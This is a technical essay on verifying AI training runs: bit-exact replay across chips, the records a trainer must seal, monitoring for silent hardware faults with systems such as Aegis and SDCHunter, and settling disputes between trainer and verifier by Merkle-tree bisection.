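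The test conditions may matter more than the number of steps. A kernel with no fixed order of operations would probably produce differing results within a few steps. But a communication library that changes its plan only when a network card fails could pass a test of any length on a network without failures. A verifier would therefore learn more from a short test on different machines and network layouts than from a long one on a single machine.

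### Identical bits on different kinds of hardware

Deterministic settings usually guarantee identical results, bit for bit, only on the same type of chip. A replay on that type would miss a design flaw that makes every such chip miscalculate in the same way, because the replay would repeat the error and match the record.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) remove this restriction in *Open-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary CPU and get the same bits. They call this property reproducibility and reserve "determinism" for identical results on the same machine.

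Different chips disagree for several reasons besides the order of addition. When computing a × b + c, some chips round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Some keep numbers that are extremely close to zero, and others replace them with zero. Random number generators also differ, so the same seed (the starting value of a random sequence) produces different sequences. Gensyn's software library makes all chips follow the same conventions. For example, Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so the library makes all other chips do the same.

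The design also lets a single machine replay a step that the cluster ran on 48 GPUs. The training data form one fixed sequence that does not depend on the number of GPUs. The machine works through the shares of all 48 GPUs one after another and adds the gradients in the order that the cluster used. Gensyn has published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step, so that many volunteers can each check a few steps.

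This slows training far more than ordinary determinism does. An optimised program in standard software trained the same model 6.8 times as fast on one machine with eight GPUs, and 5.2 times as fast on six machines. These figures exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six machines. Including it raises the six-machine figure to 6.7. Donaghy and colleagues had already reduced the slowdown by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Their 16-bit version was 12 times slower than the standard program on one machine. Partly because of the slowdown, they trained on a tenth as much text as the makers of a comparable open model.

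Few developers would accept a fivefold cost for a large run, so matching bits on a single chip type is the realistic demand for now. A verifier who distrusts that chip type needs another way to check it, and *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) offers one that does not slow down the trainer. It uses systematic tests to work out how Nvidia GPUs round and order their additions during matrix multiplication, then reproduces the results exactly on a CPU. The results matched in every test, across three GPU generations and several number formats. The method applies only to matrix multiplications, and CPUs are much slower at them, so it suits a single disputed calculation better than a long interval.

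*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an earlier scheme that replicated training exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, but only for small models of up to 117 million weights.

### Whether Gensyn met a hardware fault

Donaghy and colleagues report no silent hardware fault in the Open-1B run. They completed it in seven segments because of "engineering issues", which they do not describe further. They restarted each time from the latest checkpoint and confirmed that the restart had worked by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the previous segment.

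The absence of a fault is unsurprising, because the run was small:

48 GPUs × 27.8 days × 24 hours ≈ 32,000 GPU-hours

At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, the chance of a silent fault during the run was about one in 60. The six restarts also checked very little of the run, since with a checkpoint every 100 steps they would have repeated at most about 600 of the 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues describe how volunteers can audit the rest but report no results from such audits, so an undiscovered fault remains possible.

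In an earlier attempt at the run, a software error made one of their attention kernels return zero for part of the gradient, and they noticed only when the gradients slowly began to grow. A deterministic replay with the same kernel would have returned the same zeros and matched the record. Programming errors of this kind therefore do not cause mismatches in a deterministic run. This narrows the possible causes of a mismatch, but it also means that a matching replay is no evidence that the code was correct.

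### What the trainer must record

Deterministic settings are useless to a verifier who does not know what they were or where the replay should start. A later inquiry into a possible fault needs seven kinds of record:

| Record | What the verifier cannot decide without it |
|---|---|
| Full checkpoints | Whether the interval went wrong or the replay started from a different state |
| Random seeds and the state of the random number generators | Whether a chip erred or the replay made different random choices |
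| Order of the training data | Whether a chip erred or the trainer used other data |
| Versions and settings of all kernels | Whether a small difference is a fault or ordinary rounding |
| Order of communication | Whether a wrong gradient sum comes from a chip or from a change in the network |
| Hash of the state after each step | At which step the run and the replay parted |
| Which physical chip did which part of the work | Which chip to test |

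If the checkpoint, seeds or data order are missing, the replay usually differs greatly from the record, whether the trainer lost the information or withheld it. A file name and a seed may not be enough to reproduce the data order. Gensyn saves the number of documents already taken from each source, the exact state of the generator that chooses the next source, and any text left over from the last document.

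The trainer must also commit to these records by including their hashes in the sealed record. Xia and colleagues tested the effect of omitting some of the hashes. Without a hash of the specification, a trainer could swap the base model unnoticed. Without hashes of the batches, it could train on undeclared data, and without hashes of the checkpoints, it could forge a checkpoint in the last interval.

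If kernel versions or communication records are missing, the replay differs only slightly, as it would after a small hardware fault, and the verifier cannot tell the two causes apart. An honest trainer then loses its best defence, because it can no longer show that healthy hardware would have matched.

Hashing every step makes the search for the source of a mismatch much shorter. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and nothing in between, a mismatch at the end of the interval could have begun at any of the 100. With a hash for each step, the verifier can stop at the first difference. The verifier cannot use the hashes to tell whether a second error followed in the same interval, because the replay and the original run are in different states after the first. The overhead depends on how much data the trainer has to hash. Gensyn hashed the full state of the model, which took six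 seconds per step, and much of that time went into moving data off the GPUs. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights and measured an overhead of at most 0.74%.

The list of physical chips is easy to overlook because a replay works without it. Training software usually identifies each process by a number, and after a restart the same number may belong to a different GPU. After hundreds of interruptions, as in Meta's Llama 3 run, the number alone is little help in identifying the chip that did the work months earlier. The record should list the serial number of the chip that ran each process for every stretch of training. ByteDance's diagnosis system uses such a mapping to trace the first wrong result to a particular GPU. The trainer must seal this list with the rest of the record, before it knows which steps the verifier will check. Otherwise it could blame a false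 entry on any chip it already knows is defective.

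## Detecting faults while training is under way

A verifier with a list of chips and a hash for every step can trace a mismatch to one GPU months after the run. An honest trainer would rather avoid the mismatch by removing the faulty chip and resuming from an earlier checkpoint. This works only if the trainer notices the fault soon enough.

Suppose the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and a chip makes an error at step 1,240. If the monitoring software catches it at step 1,260, training restarts from the checkpoint at step 1,200 and the error is gone. If the software catches it only at step 1,350, the newest checkpoint, from step 1,300, already contains the error. Restarting from there leaves the error in the record, and a replay check of steps 1,200 to 1,300 will fail.

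Monitoring also produces a log of the faults it caught. After a failed check, the trainer knows which step it has to explain and can fit its story to that step. It cannot do this with a log entry that it sealed before the verifier chose which steps to check, although such an entry has other weaknesses.

### Checking a matrix multiplication by its sums

The most detailed published account of such monitoring describes Aegis, the ByteDance system whose 18 incidents gave the rate of one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues designed it to work in two stages. Checks that need little computation run alongside the training and flag suspicious calculations. A slower stage then confirms or dismisses each suspicion, and Aegis reports only confirmed faults.

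Most of the computation in training consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and the main check for this relies on a simple identity:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

Here A and B are the two matrices, and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by 1 adds up each of its rows. The left side therefore gives the row sums of the finished product, and the right side reaches the same sums without computing the product. In a small example:

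```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    AB = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]         [43 50]
```

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The same sums can be calculated by adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the result: 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. If the chip returns 58 instead of 50, the row sums of the product become 41 and 101, while the second calculation still gives 41 and 93. The difference shows an error of 8 somewhere in the second row.

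The check takes little compute. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the second method needs one multiplication for every 4,096 in the full product.

*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) traces this technique to work by Huang and Abraham in the 1980s and describes a refinement by Jou and Abraham that finds the column containing the error. The software multiplies each entry by its column number before adding up the row. In the example, the second row should then give 43×1 + 50×2 = 143, but the corrupted row gives 43×1 + 58×2 = 159. Dividing the new difference of 16 by the old difference of 8 gives 2, so the error is in column 2. With two errors in the same row, the ratio no longer identifies a column.

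Errors in one row can also cancel, for instance if one entry is 8 too high and another is 8 too low. And the check cannot detect a value in A or B that was wrong before the multiplication, because both routes use it.

### Why rounding hides faults

Training software usually stores the results of these multiplications in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 50, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so rounding changes each entry by up to 0.125. In a row of 4,096 such entries, the changes typically add up to about 5. The two routes then differ by about 5 even on healthy hardware, so an error of 1 in a single entry can't be distinguished from rounding. A threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms would miss most faults.

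A GPU's matrix units add up products in a 32-bit format and round the result to bfloat16 for storage only at the end. Near 50, 32-bit numbers are 65,536 times closer together than bfloat16 numbers. Aegis computes its row sums from the 32-bit values, before they are rounded.

To measure the gain, Lei and colleagues inserted artificial errors of various sizes. They measured each error in units of the typical difference between the two 32-bit sums for that operation on healthy hardware. The 32-bit check caught 98% of errors one unit in size, while a check on the rounded bfloat16 results caught none. The bfloat16 check became equally reliable only for errors about 10,000 times as large. In production, ByteDance never managed to locate a fault with bfloat16 sums.

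Reading the 32-bit values inside the matrix unit requires a custom kernel, and many trainers use closed programs from the chip's manufacturer. Napolean and colleagues avoid the need for a custom kernel by having the manufacturer's program output 32-bit results, checking those, and rounding afterwards. They report that the extra memory traffic adds 3% to 58% to the multiplication time on an Nvidia H100, and adds least when each entry is a sum of many products. The check gives the trainer the position and size of each error, which it can log.

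### The attention check and work done twice

Aegis checks attention with a different identity. For each word, attention computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each word it considers, with weights that add up to 1. To compute the gradient of the values, dV, training divides the gradient of the attention output, dO, among the values in proportion to the same weights. Because the weights add up to 1, each column of dV must have the same sum as the matching column of dO.

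For two words with one number each, let dO be 4 and 8. The first word's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the second word's are 0.5 and 0.5. Then:

dV₁ = 0.75×4 + 0.5×8 = 7

dV₂ = 0.25×4 + 0.5×8 = 5

Both columns add up to 12. If a chip turns the weight 0.25 into 0.5, dV₂ becomes 6 and the sum becomes 13, so the check fails. The software recalculates the weights for this step from earlier results, and an error in any of several earlier calculations also stops the weights from adding up to 1. This one comparison therefore covers much of the attention calculation with little compute.

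Aegis also uses calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after computing the loss and recalculates them when it needs them for the gradients. On healthy hardware with deterministic kernels, both calculations give the same bits. Aegis reduces each result to a short fingerprint in which every bit records whether the number of ones in that position was odd or even. A single flipped bit therefore changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel out.

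Comparing fingerprints requires no threshold because they must match exactly, and it works for almost any operation. Aegis takes a fingerprint only at the end of each chain of recalculated operations, because an error earlier in the chain normally carries through to the end.

### Confirming a suspicion

A mismatch between two fingerprints confirms a fault. A suspicious row sum needs a further test, because the difference could come from rounding. Aegis saves the affected row of A and the matching row of the result; the weights in B usually remain in the GPU's memory. It later recalculates the result row and compares it with the saved one bit for bit.

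Trainers often split a large model into stages on different GPUs, and each stage regularly waits for data from its neighbours. Aegis runs its replays during these waits and reserves a short period at the end of each step for any that did not fit.

Aegis also limits the number of replays by adjusting the threshold. Whenever a difference exceeds the threshold, Aegis queues a replay and raises the threshold, for example by doubling it. It lowers the threshold again after a period in which no difference exceeds it. A burst of large errors could therefore cause Aegis to miss smaller ones that follow soon after.

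A chip that makes exactly the same mistake twice is harder to catch. Its two fingerprints agree, and a replay on the same chip reproduces the wrong row, so the system dismisses a justified alarm. Napolean and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own method, which also recalculates on the same chip. The gap seems to have mattered little at ByteDance, because the faults that Lei and colleagues saw were intermittent. When they trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, only one run gave a different loss. But a method that compares a chip with itself will mostly find intermittent faults, so the low number of perfectly repeatable faults in its results is weak evidence that they are rare.

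### How Aegis performed

Aegis slowed production training jobs on around 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. ByteDance kept the slowdown this low by computing the row sums for only a sample of the multiplications. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, checking every type of matrix multiplication without sampling slowed training by 2.35% on average. For the example run of 90 days on 10,000 GPUs, 0.86% comes to about 186,000 GPU-hours, or about 17,000 for each of the eleven expected incidents.

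The comparison of work done twice detected 12 of the 18 incidents, and the row sums, the attention check and the warnings described below detected the other 6. The fingerprints cover more types of operation, and ByteDance used the other checks only sparingly, so these counts don't show that the fingerprints are twice as sensitive.

Lei and colleagues also tested Aegis on eight machines with known silent faults, running a training task ten times on each. Aegis found a fault on all eight, though no single detection method caught them all. ByteDance had already identified these machines in production, where Aegis was the main detector, so the result may partly reflect how they were chosen.

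ByteDance's use of other methods to search for missed faults is a better test. The search found only one more faulty GPU, mentioned earlier, whose fault had affected an operation outside the main body of the network.

At the end of each step, Aegis compares GPUs that do the same part of the work on different data. It issues a warning if one GPU's row sums disagree far more than those of the others, for example a million times more. Engineers traced 11 of the 21 warnings to GPUs with reproducible faults, and one of the other ten remains unexplained. A warning can be useful before anyone confirms it, as one machine that drew a warning later had a confirmed fault.

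Even a confirmed detection can come from a software bug rather than a hardware fault. In one case, a bug in the training software made a kernel write outside its own area of memory, and the two calculations differed just as they would have on a faulty chip. A verifier should therefore take "confirmed" in such a log to mean only that two calculations disagreed, and still look for the cause.

### Watching the loss

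Many trainers use a much simpler method and watch for sudden jumps in the loss and the size of the gradient. This adds almost no computation, but Zheng and colleagues found that it detected only 25% of the known defective GPUs at ByteDance. When they injected artificial faults, monitoring the loss detected 16% of them and monitoring the gradient size detected 17%. On average, the alarm came 127 steps after the fault for the loss and 109 for the gradient size. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the newest checkpoint would usually contain the error by then.

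Many errors do not visibly change a large model's loss. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in the calculation by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed by less than 5% from that of an undisturbed run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

In earlier work, He and colleagues monitored the running averages that the update rule keeps and raised an alarm when these left mathematically derived limits. In the ByteDance tests, this method detected half of the known defective GPUs and a third of the injected faults, with an average delay of 25 steps. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao looked for potentially harmful weight updates and recomputed the latest step when they found one, which limited the damage in experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

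Methods like these protect the model, so a trainer using them can safely ignore faults too small to harm it. A verifier who compares bits cannot ignore those faults, because even a tiny error can produce a mismatch. Monitoring could therefore serve the trainer's own needs well and still leave many unexplained mismatches in the record.

Some harmful faults are also hard to see in the loss. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from ReplayAudit's) flipped bits in different parts of two small language models during training. Errors in the queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its weights, changed the loss only modestly at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in several other places caused bigger jumps that later faded. The experiment corrupted a large number of values, 100,000, in each affected step, so it is better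 evidence for which errors do the most damage than for how much damage they do.

These errors would also pass Aegis's attention check if they occurred before attention began, because attention weights computed from wrong queries still add up to 1. Aegis would have to catch them with its row sums or fingerprints. *TrainSDC* proposes calculating the queries and keys twice and comparing fingerprints, with lighter checks elsewhere. The whole scheme slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

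### Comparing copies and repeating calculations

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of two coding models, the larger on 6,144 GPUs. A large run trains several copies of a model at once. The copies process different data, but they combine their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights should remain identical to the bit. Poolside checks this by periodically hashing each copy's weights and comparing the hashes.

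If a chip miscalculates the update for one copy, that copy's hash differs from the others. But if a chip miscalculates a gradient before the copies combine their gradients, the error enters the shared sum. All copies then apply the same wrong update, and their hashes agree. Hash comparisons between copies therefore don't check most of the training computation.

They have still proved useful. In one run, Poolside identified a machine whose faulty arithmetic pushed the size of the overall gradient to about a million. The machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the values in those runs were smaller. With a record of which chip did which work, a verifier would know to check those earlier runs as well.

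After isolating the machine, Poolside continued training "through a short correction period". This suggests that at least some of the corrupted steps remained in the run. If so, a replay of those steps would fail even though the trainer had found and published the cause. The hash checks also exposed several software errors, including one that stored certain settings at a different precision in one copy than in the others.

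The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a 560-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a check that needs only one chip. The software repeats the gradient calculation for attention on the same chip and compares the results bit for bit. Meituan's engineers chose this calculation because they found it the most sensitive to silent faults. They can set the software to repeat it more often to catch more faults, or less often to save computing time.

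Such sampling is better at finding faulty chips than at keeping errors out of the training record. Suppose the software repeats one calculation in 100, and a faulty chip makes one error a day in that kind of calculation. Each error then has a 1% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one in 60 days is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Even when the software catches one, dozens of earlier errors may remain, because the rollback removes only those made since the restored checkpoint. Aegis's sampled row sums have the same limitation. But once an error is caught, the log identifies the chip, which makes it easier to explain a mismatch found later in work the chip did a week before the detection.

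Meta compares chips with each other. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes training on AMD GPUs at Meta, mostly for recommendation systems. Meta uses a checksum and a replay to flag steps that give different results when repeated, as in Google's method for Gemini 2.5. The check also distinguishes errors on a chip from differences in the order of communication.

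The system then runs a vote among all the GPUs in the affected machine by comparing the results of every pair, which means 28 comparisons for eight GPUs. If one GPU is faulty, its result differs from those of all seven others, while each healthy GPU's result differs only from the faulty one's. The system automatically takes the whole machine out of service. Meta uses the same check on new machines before they join the cluster.

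A vote among GPUs can expose a chip that makes the same mistake every time, which comparing the chip's results only with each other would miss. The vote fails if the faulty GPU calculates correctly during it, or if all the GPUs share a design flaw and agree on the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues do not report the method's overhead or how many faults it has found in training, so its coverage is hard to compare with that of Aegis.

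### What remains uncovered

Every method leaves some calculations unchecked. Aegis has no sensors for certain simple operations that handle each number separately, and it checks only a sample of many of the others. Complete coverage would be very slow. When Zheng and colleagues hashed the output of every kernel, the running time rose by 684%. Hashing only the data that GPUs send each other added 4.3% but cannot show which calculation went wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe permanent monitoring of this kind as future work.

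Data transfers between GPUs may be a smaller gap in detection. Lei and colleagues traced incidents to computation and memory but none to communication, perhaps because network links have several layers of error detection.

An empty fault log is therefore weak evidence that a run had no faults, unless the verifier knows which operations the software checked and how often. The sealed specification should include these settings. Otherwise a trainer could switch off the monitoring for a while and later present the lack of recorded faults as a sign of healthy hardware, or as an excuse for not noticing any.

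### What a fault log can prove

The trainer writes its own log, and sealing the log prevents later edits but does not make it true. Xia and colleagues note that the provider could have made up the losses and update sizes in ReplayAudit before sealing them, so the verifier has to recompute them. Liu (2026) makes the same point in *Auditability Is Not One Property* about small agents trained by reinforcement learning. A chain of hashes and an exact replay can verify a record, but they cannot establish that whoever made it was honest.

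A log entry becomes more than a claim when the verifier can recompute parts of it. Aegis already stores the name of the operation, the position of the error and the type of check, and reports which device was involved. Adding hashes would connect this information to the training record:

| Content of the log entry | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|
| Step, operation and position of the error | Whether a replay first departs from the original calculation there |
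| Hash of the inputs | Whether a replay arrives at the same inputs |
| The wrong result and the repeated result | Whether healthy hardware gives the repeated result |
| Serial number of the chip | Whether the sealed list assigns this work to that chip |
| Checkpoint from which training resumed | Whether the repeated steps lead from there to the recorded state |

Recording a faulty matrix multiplication takes little storage. A row of 4,096 numbers in bfloat16 occupies eight kilobytes, and the verifier can recover the weights by replaying from the checkpoint. It could then recompute that row on a CPU using Badash and colleagues' method for reproducing GPU multiplications exactly. If two fingerprints don't match, a replay shows which one was correct.

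None of these checks proves that a chip produced the wrong value. A dishonest trainer could take a correct result, change a few bits and log the altered result as a fault. If the trainer then rolled back and repeated the steps correctly, the false entry would not affect the final model, so the verifier would have little need to rely on it.

The discarded steps could still matter under a rule that limits what companies train, because a trainer might invent hundreds of faults to account for computing time it spent on an undeclared model. The trainer should therefore keep the hashes and checkpoints of discarded steps, and the verifier should replay a few of them. The replay should match the trainer's records except for the faulty calculation and whatever depended on it.

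The log entry matters much more when a fault remains in the final record, because the replay fails and the trainer offers the entry as the reason. A trainer who knows where it cheated can prepare false entries for those steps. Suppose it cheated in 200 of 1,000 intervals and the verifier replays ten, of which about two will fail. If the trainer can explain failures afterwards, it needs only two plausible stories. If the verifier accepts only faults logged before the challenge, the trainer must declare all 200 in advance, in a run where, at ByteDance's rate, about eleven incidents would be expected. This rule also disadvantages an honest trainer, because it cannot log a fault that its monitoring missed.

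## Finding where the computations part and whose is wrong

A verifier may replay an interval and get a hash that differs from the recorded one, with no entry in the trainer's fault log to explain the mismatch. The verifier first has to make sure that its own result is right, because a faulty chip in its own cluster would cause the same mismatch. It then has to find the operation where the two computations first differ. An interval of 100 steps on thousands of GPUs is too large to examine in detail, but a single matrix multiplication with known inputs can be repeated a million times.

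### Repeating the replay on other machines

The verifier should repeat the replay on different machines, since a chip that makes the same mistake every time would confirm its own error. If the training is deterministic, the verifier can read the results as follows:

| Results | Explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| One replay differs from the record, but the others match it | A machine of the verifier's is faulty | Accept the interval and test that machine |
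| The replays keep differing from one another | The verifier's software or several of its machines are at fault | Repair the set-up before judging the record |
| The replays agree with one another and differ from the record | The record is wrong, for an unknown reason | Search for the operation where they part |
| The same, but all replays share one defect | The record may be right | Replay on an independent set-up |

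The last two cases look identical at first. Two independent chip faults would almost never produce the same wrong bits, so agreement between replays practically rules out a random fault on the verifier's side. It doesn't rule out a mistake shared by all the verifier's machines, such as the wrong version of a kernel, and more replays on the same set-up would only repeat that mistake. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) warns of related faults among parties who use the same data centre, so a second set-up should share as little as possible with the first.

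A replay on healthy machines gives the correct result but does not normally reproduce the fault. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in a run on 1,024 machines that did not recur when engineers replayed the run on 512 of them, because those 512 did not include the faulty machine. The clean replay did not help the engineers, who were looking for the fault, but a verifier can use a clean replay as the reference for checking the record.

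When several parties have an interest in the outcome, each can run a replay and the majority can decide. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for outsourced fine-tuning. After the trainer has committed to its results, a committee with an odd number of members, most of them assumed honest, replays randomly drawn intervals. The members check whether the trainer's gradients differ from their own by more than honest replays on different GPUs differed in earlier calibration runs. They use this tolerance instead of comparing bits because they may own different types of GPU. In tests with fixed settings, the check wrongly rejected honest training less than 0.5% of the time and caught every attack tried.

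A committee like this can outvote a member with a bad chip. But, as with any tolerance, small faults on the trainer's side go unnoticed and large ones look like deliberate changes. The committee also votes on a whole interval, up to 2,000 steps in the tests, so the vote does little to locate the error.

### SDCHunter: comparing two halves of a cluster

With a hash for every step, the verifier can identify the step where the computations diverged. Finding the error within that step is harder. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) points out that one wrong gradient from one machine can contaminate the update of the entire cluster. Thousands of healthy GPUs may hold wrong numbers by the end of the step, so the verifier has to find the earliest wrong number.

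SDCHunter, the diagnosis system Zheng and colleagues used to find 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance, works in two phases to determine where computations diverge and which one is wrong. It reloads a checkpoint, divides the cluster into two replicas, each with half of the data-parallel groups, and feeds both replicas the same data. With eight groups, for example, groups 0 to 3 could form one replica and groups 4 to 7 the other, with groups 0 and 4 working on the same examples.

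Within each group, SDCHunter hashes the data that one stage of the model sends to the next and compares the hashes of the two replicas. If groups 0 and 4 send different data from the same stage, one of them has made an error. Two replicas aren't enough to tell which, so SDCHunter runs a third on spare healthy machines and compares all three. Engineers then remove the suspicious group and resume training from the last verified checkpoint.

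The second phase runs separately from the training job. SDCHunter replays the problematic step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, this time hashing all the intermediate results, and compares the hashes layer by layer. The first difference identifies the kernel that produced it, and the system's record of which GPU did which work identifies the chip.

Working in two phases limits the overhead. Hashing at the stage boundaries slowed training by less than 4% in tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, whereas hashing after every layer would slow it by 37%. The first phase replayed fewer than 100 steps and let training resume within an hour. The second phase found the faulty GPU in less than another hour.

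SDCHunter detected 91% of the artificial faults that Zheng and colleagues injected, on average three steps after they occurred. The researchers don't explain the other 9%, though rounding may have removed some errors before they reached a stage boundary. They also report that SDCHunter detected all the confirmed defective GPUs from production. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test set may have consisted of the 40 GPUs that SDCHunter itself had found. The published percentages for competing methods all fit a set of that size, and SDCHunter would be almost certain to detect every GPU it had already found.

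SDCHunter needs at least one healthy replica. It can handle several faulty groups as long as they don't all produce the same wrong hash. If every replica made the same error, the comparison would find nothing, and engineers would have to use known-good machines and the vendor's tests instead.

Close monitoring can also hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, apparently because the monitoring changed the timing of the work. Errors also appeared that had not occurred in the original run. A verifier can monitor its own healthy machines closely, but a suspect chip that makes few errors under heavy monitoring may still be faulty.

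### Two groupings and one matching prefix

ByteDance has also used a simpler search that needs no hashes inside the training step. Wan and colleagues describe it as part of a system called ByteRobust. The engineers divide the machines into groups, run a shortened version of the job on each group and note which group goes wrong. They then divide the machines differently and repeat the test.

In an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, the engineers first test six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. For the second test, they group machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so it must be the faulty one.

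This method works if there is only one faulty machine and it makes an error in both tests. Wan and colleagues say that incidents typically involve one faulty machine. The second condition is harder to meet, since a machine that errs in half of all tests would err in both only a quarter of the time. ByteRobust uses the method as a last resort, after hardware tests, a restart and a return to older code have all failed. Across 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of failures reached this stage.

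OpGuard, the system that Zhou and colleagues built with ByteDance, compares two runs that should give the same results, one suspect and one trusted. It computes fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of each main operation, such as a normalisation or an attention block, and uses them to find how far the runs match bit for bit from the start of the computation. Engineers can then begin their search at the first operation after the matching prefix.

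OpGuard pairs up corresponding operations in the two programs, even if one program combines several operations in a single kernel or carries some out in a different order. Both runs must use the same data, random choices and rules for adding numbers. On a new model, engineers typically find two to ten harmless differences, for instance in unused padding at the edge of an array, and set OpGuard to ignore them.

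OpGuard led engineers to the cause in all 20 production failures on which they used it, most of them software bugs. This depended on exact comparison. When Zhou and colleagues removed the deterministic settings and tolerated differences of up to 0.001, OpGuard identified the same operation in only 7 of the 20 cases. With a tolerance of 0.00001, it did so in 10.

These methods differ in how much they could help a verifier who arrives months later. SDCHunter's first phase and ByteRobust's grouping need the suspect machines and a fault that recurs. If a chip errs in one step in 1,000, a replay of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of catching it. OpGuard can compare a healthy replay with a single captured run, so the fault need not recur, but someone must have saved fingerprints during the original run. In its usual mode, OpGuard slows training by 25% to 45%, too much for an entire large run.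 A lighter mode that checks only certain data passing between GPUs slows it by about 1%. If the trainer stored and sealed fingerprints at those points, a verifier could narrow down the source of a mismatch without the original machines.

### Settling a dispute by repeated halving

Unlike engineers at one company, who can share their data and trust one another's results, a trainer and a verifier may each insist that the other has miscalculated. The court or regulator deciding the dispute may lack the hardware to rerun even one training step. Arun and colleagues credit Canetti, Riva and Rothblum with a solution from 2013. If two parties start from the same state and reach different results, at some operation they must have had the same inputs and obtained different outputs. A referee only has to find that operation and recompute it.

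To prepare for the search, each party hashes the result of every operation. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left. The resulting structure is called a Merkle tree. Each hash in it summarises a block of results, so the referee can compare hundreds of results by comparing two short hashes.

Suppose the disputed step has 1,024 operations and the parties first differ at operation 700. The referee begins with the hashes that summarise operations 1 to 512. They agree, so the first difference must lie in the second half. Each further comparison halves the range again:

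| Round | Operations compared | Hashes | Operations still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | agree | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | agree | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | agree | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | agree | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | agree | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | agree | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | agree | 700 |

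Ten rounds are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A billion operations would take only thirty. The parties agree on everything before operation 700, so they agree on its inputs. The referee recomputes that operation and sees whose output is correct.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* applies this search to whole checkpoints. An auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree, and the search finds two consecutive checkpoints where the trainer and auditor agree on the first but not the second. A judge with modest computing power can then examine the training between them and penalise the trainer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

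Verde continues the search down to a single operation. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, and if their results differ, a referee looks for the first training step where they diverge, then the first operation within that step. Arun and colleagues dropped the repeated halving because each level needs fewer than 100 short hashes, which are quicker to send all at once. Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The referee accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, whereas a simple majority vote needs most of them to be. If every trainer is wrong, the referee accepts a wrong result.

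### A search that an honest trainer may be unable to complete

Storing hashes for every operation of a long run would take a lot of storage, so Verde's trainers save only some checkpoints at first. If there is a dispute, they rerun the disputed stretch and save more detail. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the training in total.

This assumes that a trainer's rerun reproduces its original results. If the trainer's chip made a one-off error, the rerun gives the correct values and so produces a different checkpoint from the one the trainer committed to. The trainer then has no intermediate hashes that match the committed checkpoint. The referee would see a trainer who cannot support its own record, just as it would if the trainer had made up the checkpoint.

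The honest trainer's best course is to stop disputing. Its rerun now matches the verifier's replay, so both sides agree that the record is wrong and that healthy hardware gives a different result. But they can locate the fault only as precisely as the hashes saved during the original run allow, and without those hashes neither side can tell which operation failed.

If the trainer saved the wrong output itself, the verifier can insert that output into its own replay at the disputed operation and continue from there. If the rest of the interval then matches the record, this one output accounts for the entire mismatch. If it don't match, something else went wrong later in the interval and the search has to continue. Without this check, a trainer could point to a real hardware error and leave a false entry a few steps later unexplained.

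### What the referee's answer leaves open

A Verde referee may find any of three differences at the disputed operation. If the parties carried out different operations, the referee looks up which one the specification requires. If they used different inputs, the referee checks the hashes to see whose input came from the starting checkpoint or an earlier operation. The referee has to calculate something only if the parties carried out the same operation on the same inputs but got different outputs.

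Whether the mismatch is in the inputs or the outputs does not reliably show whether the chip was faulty or the trainer cheated. A faulty arithmetic unit would produce different outputs, but a trainer who altered a correct output before hashing it would leave exactly the same evidence. The referee's recomputation shows only that the recorded output is wrong.

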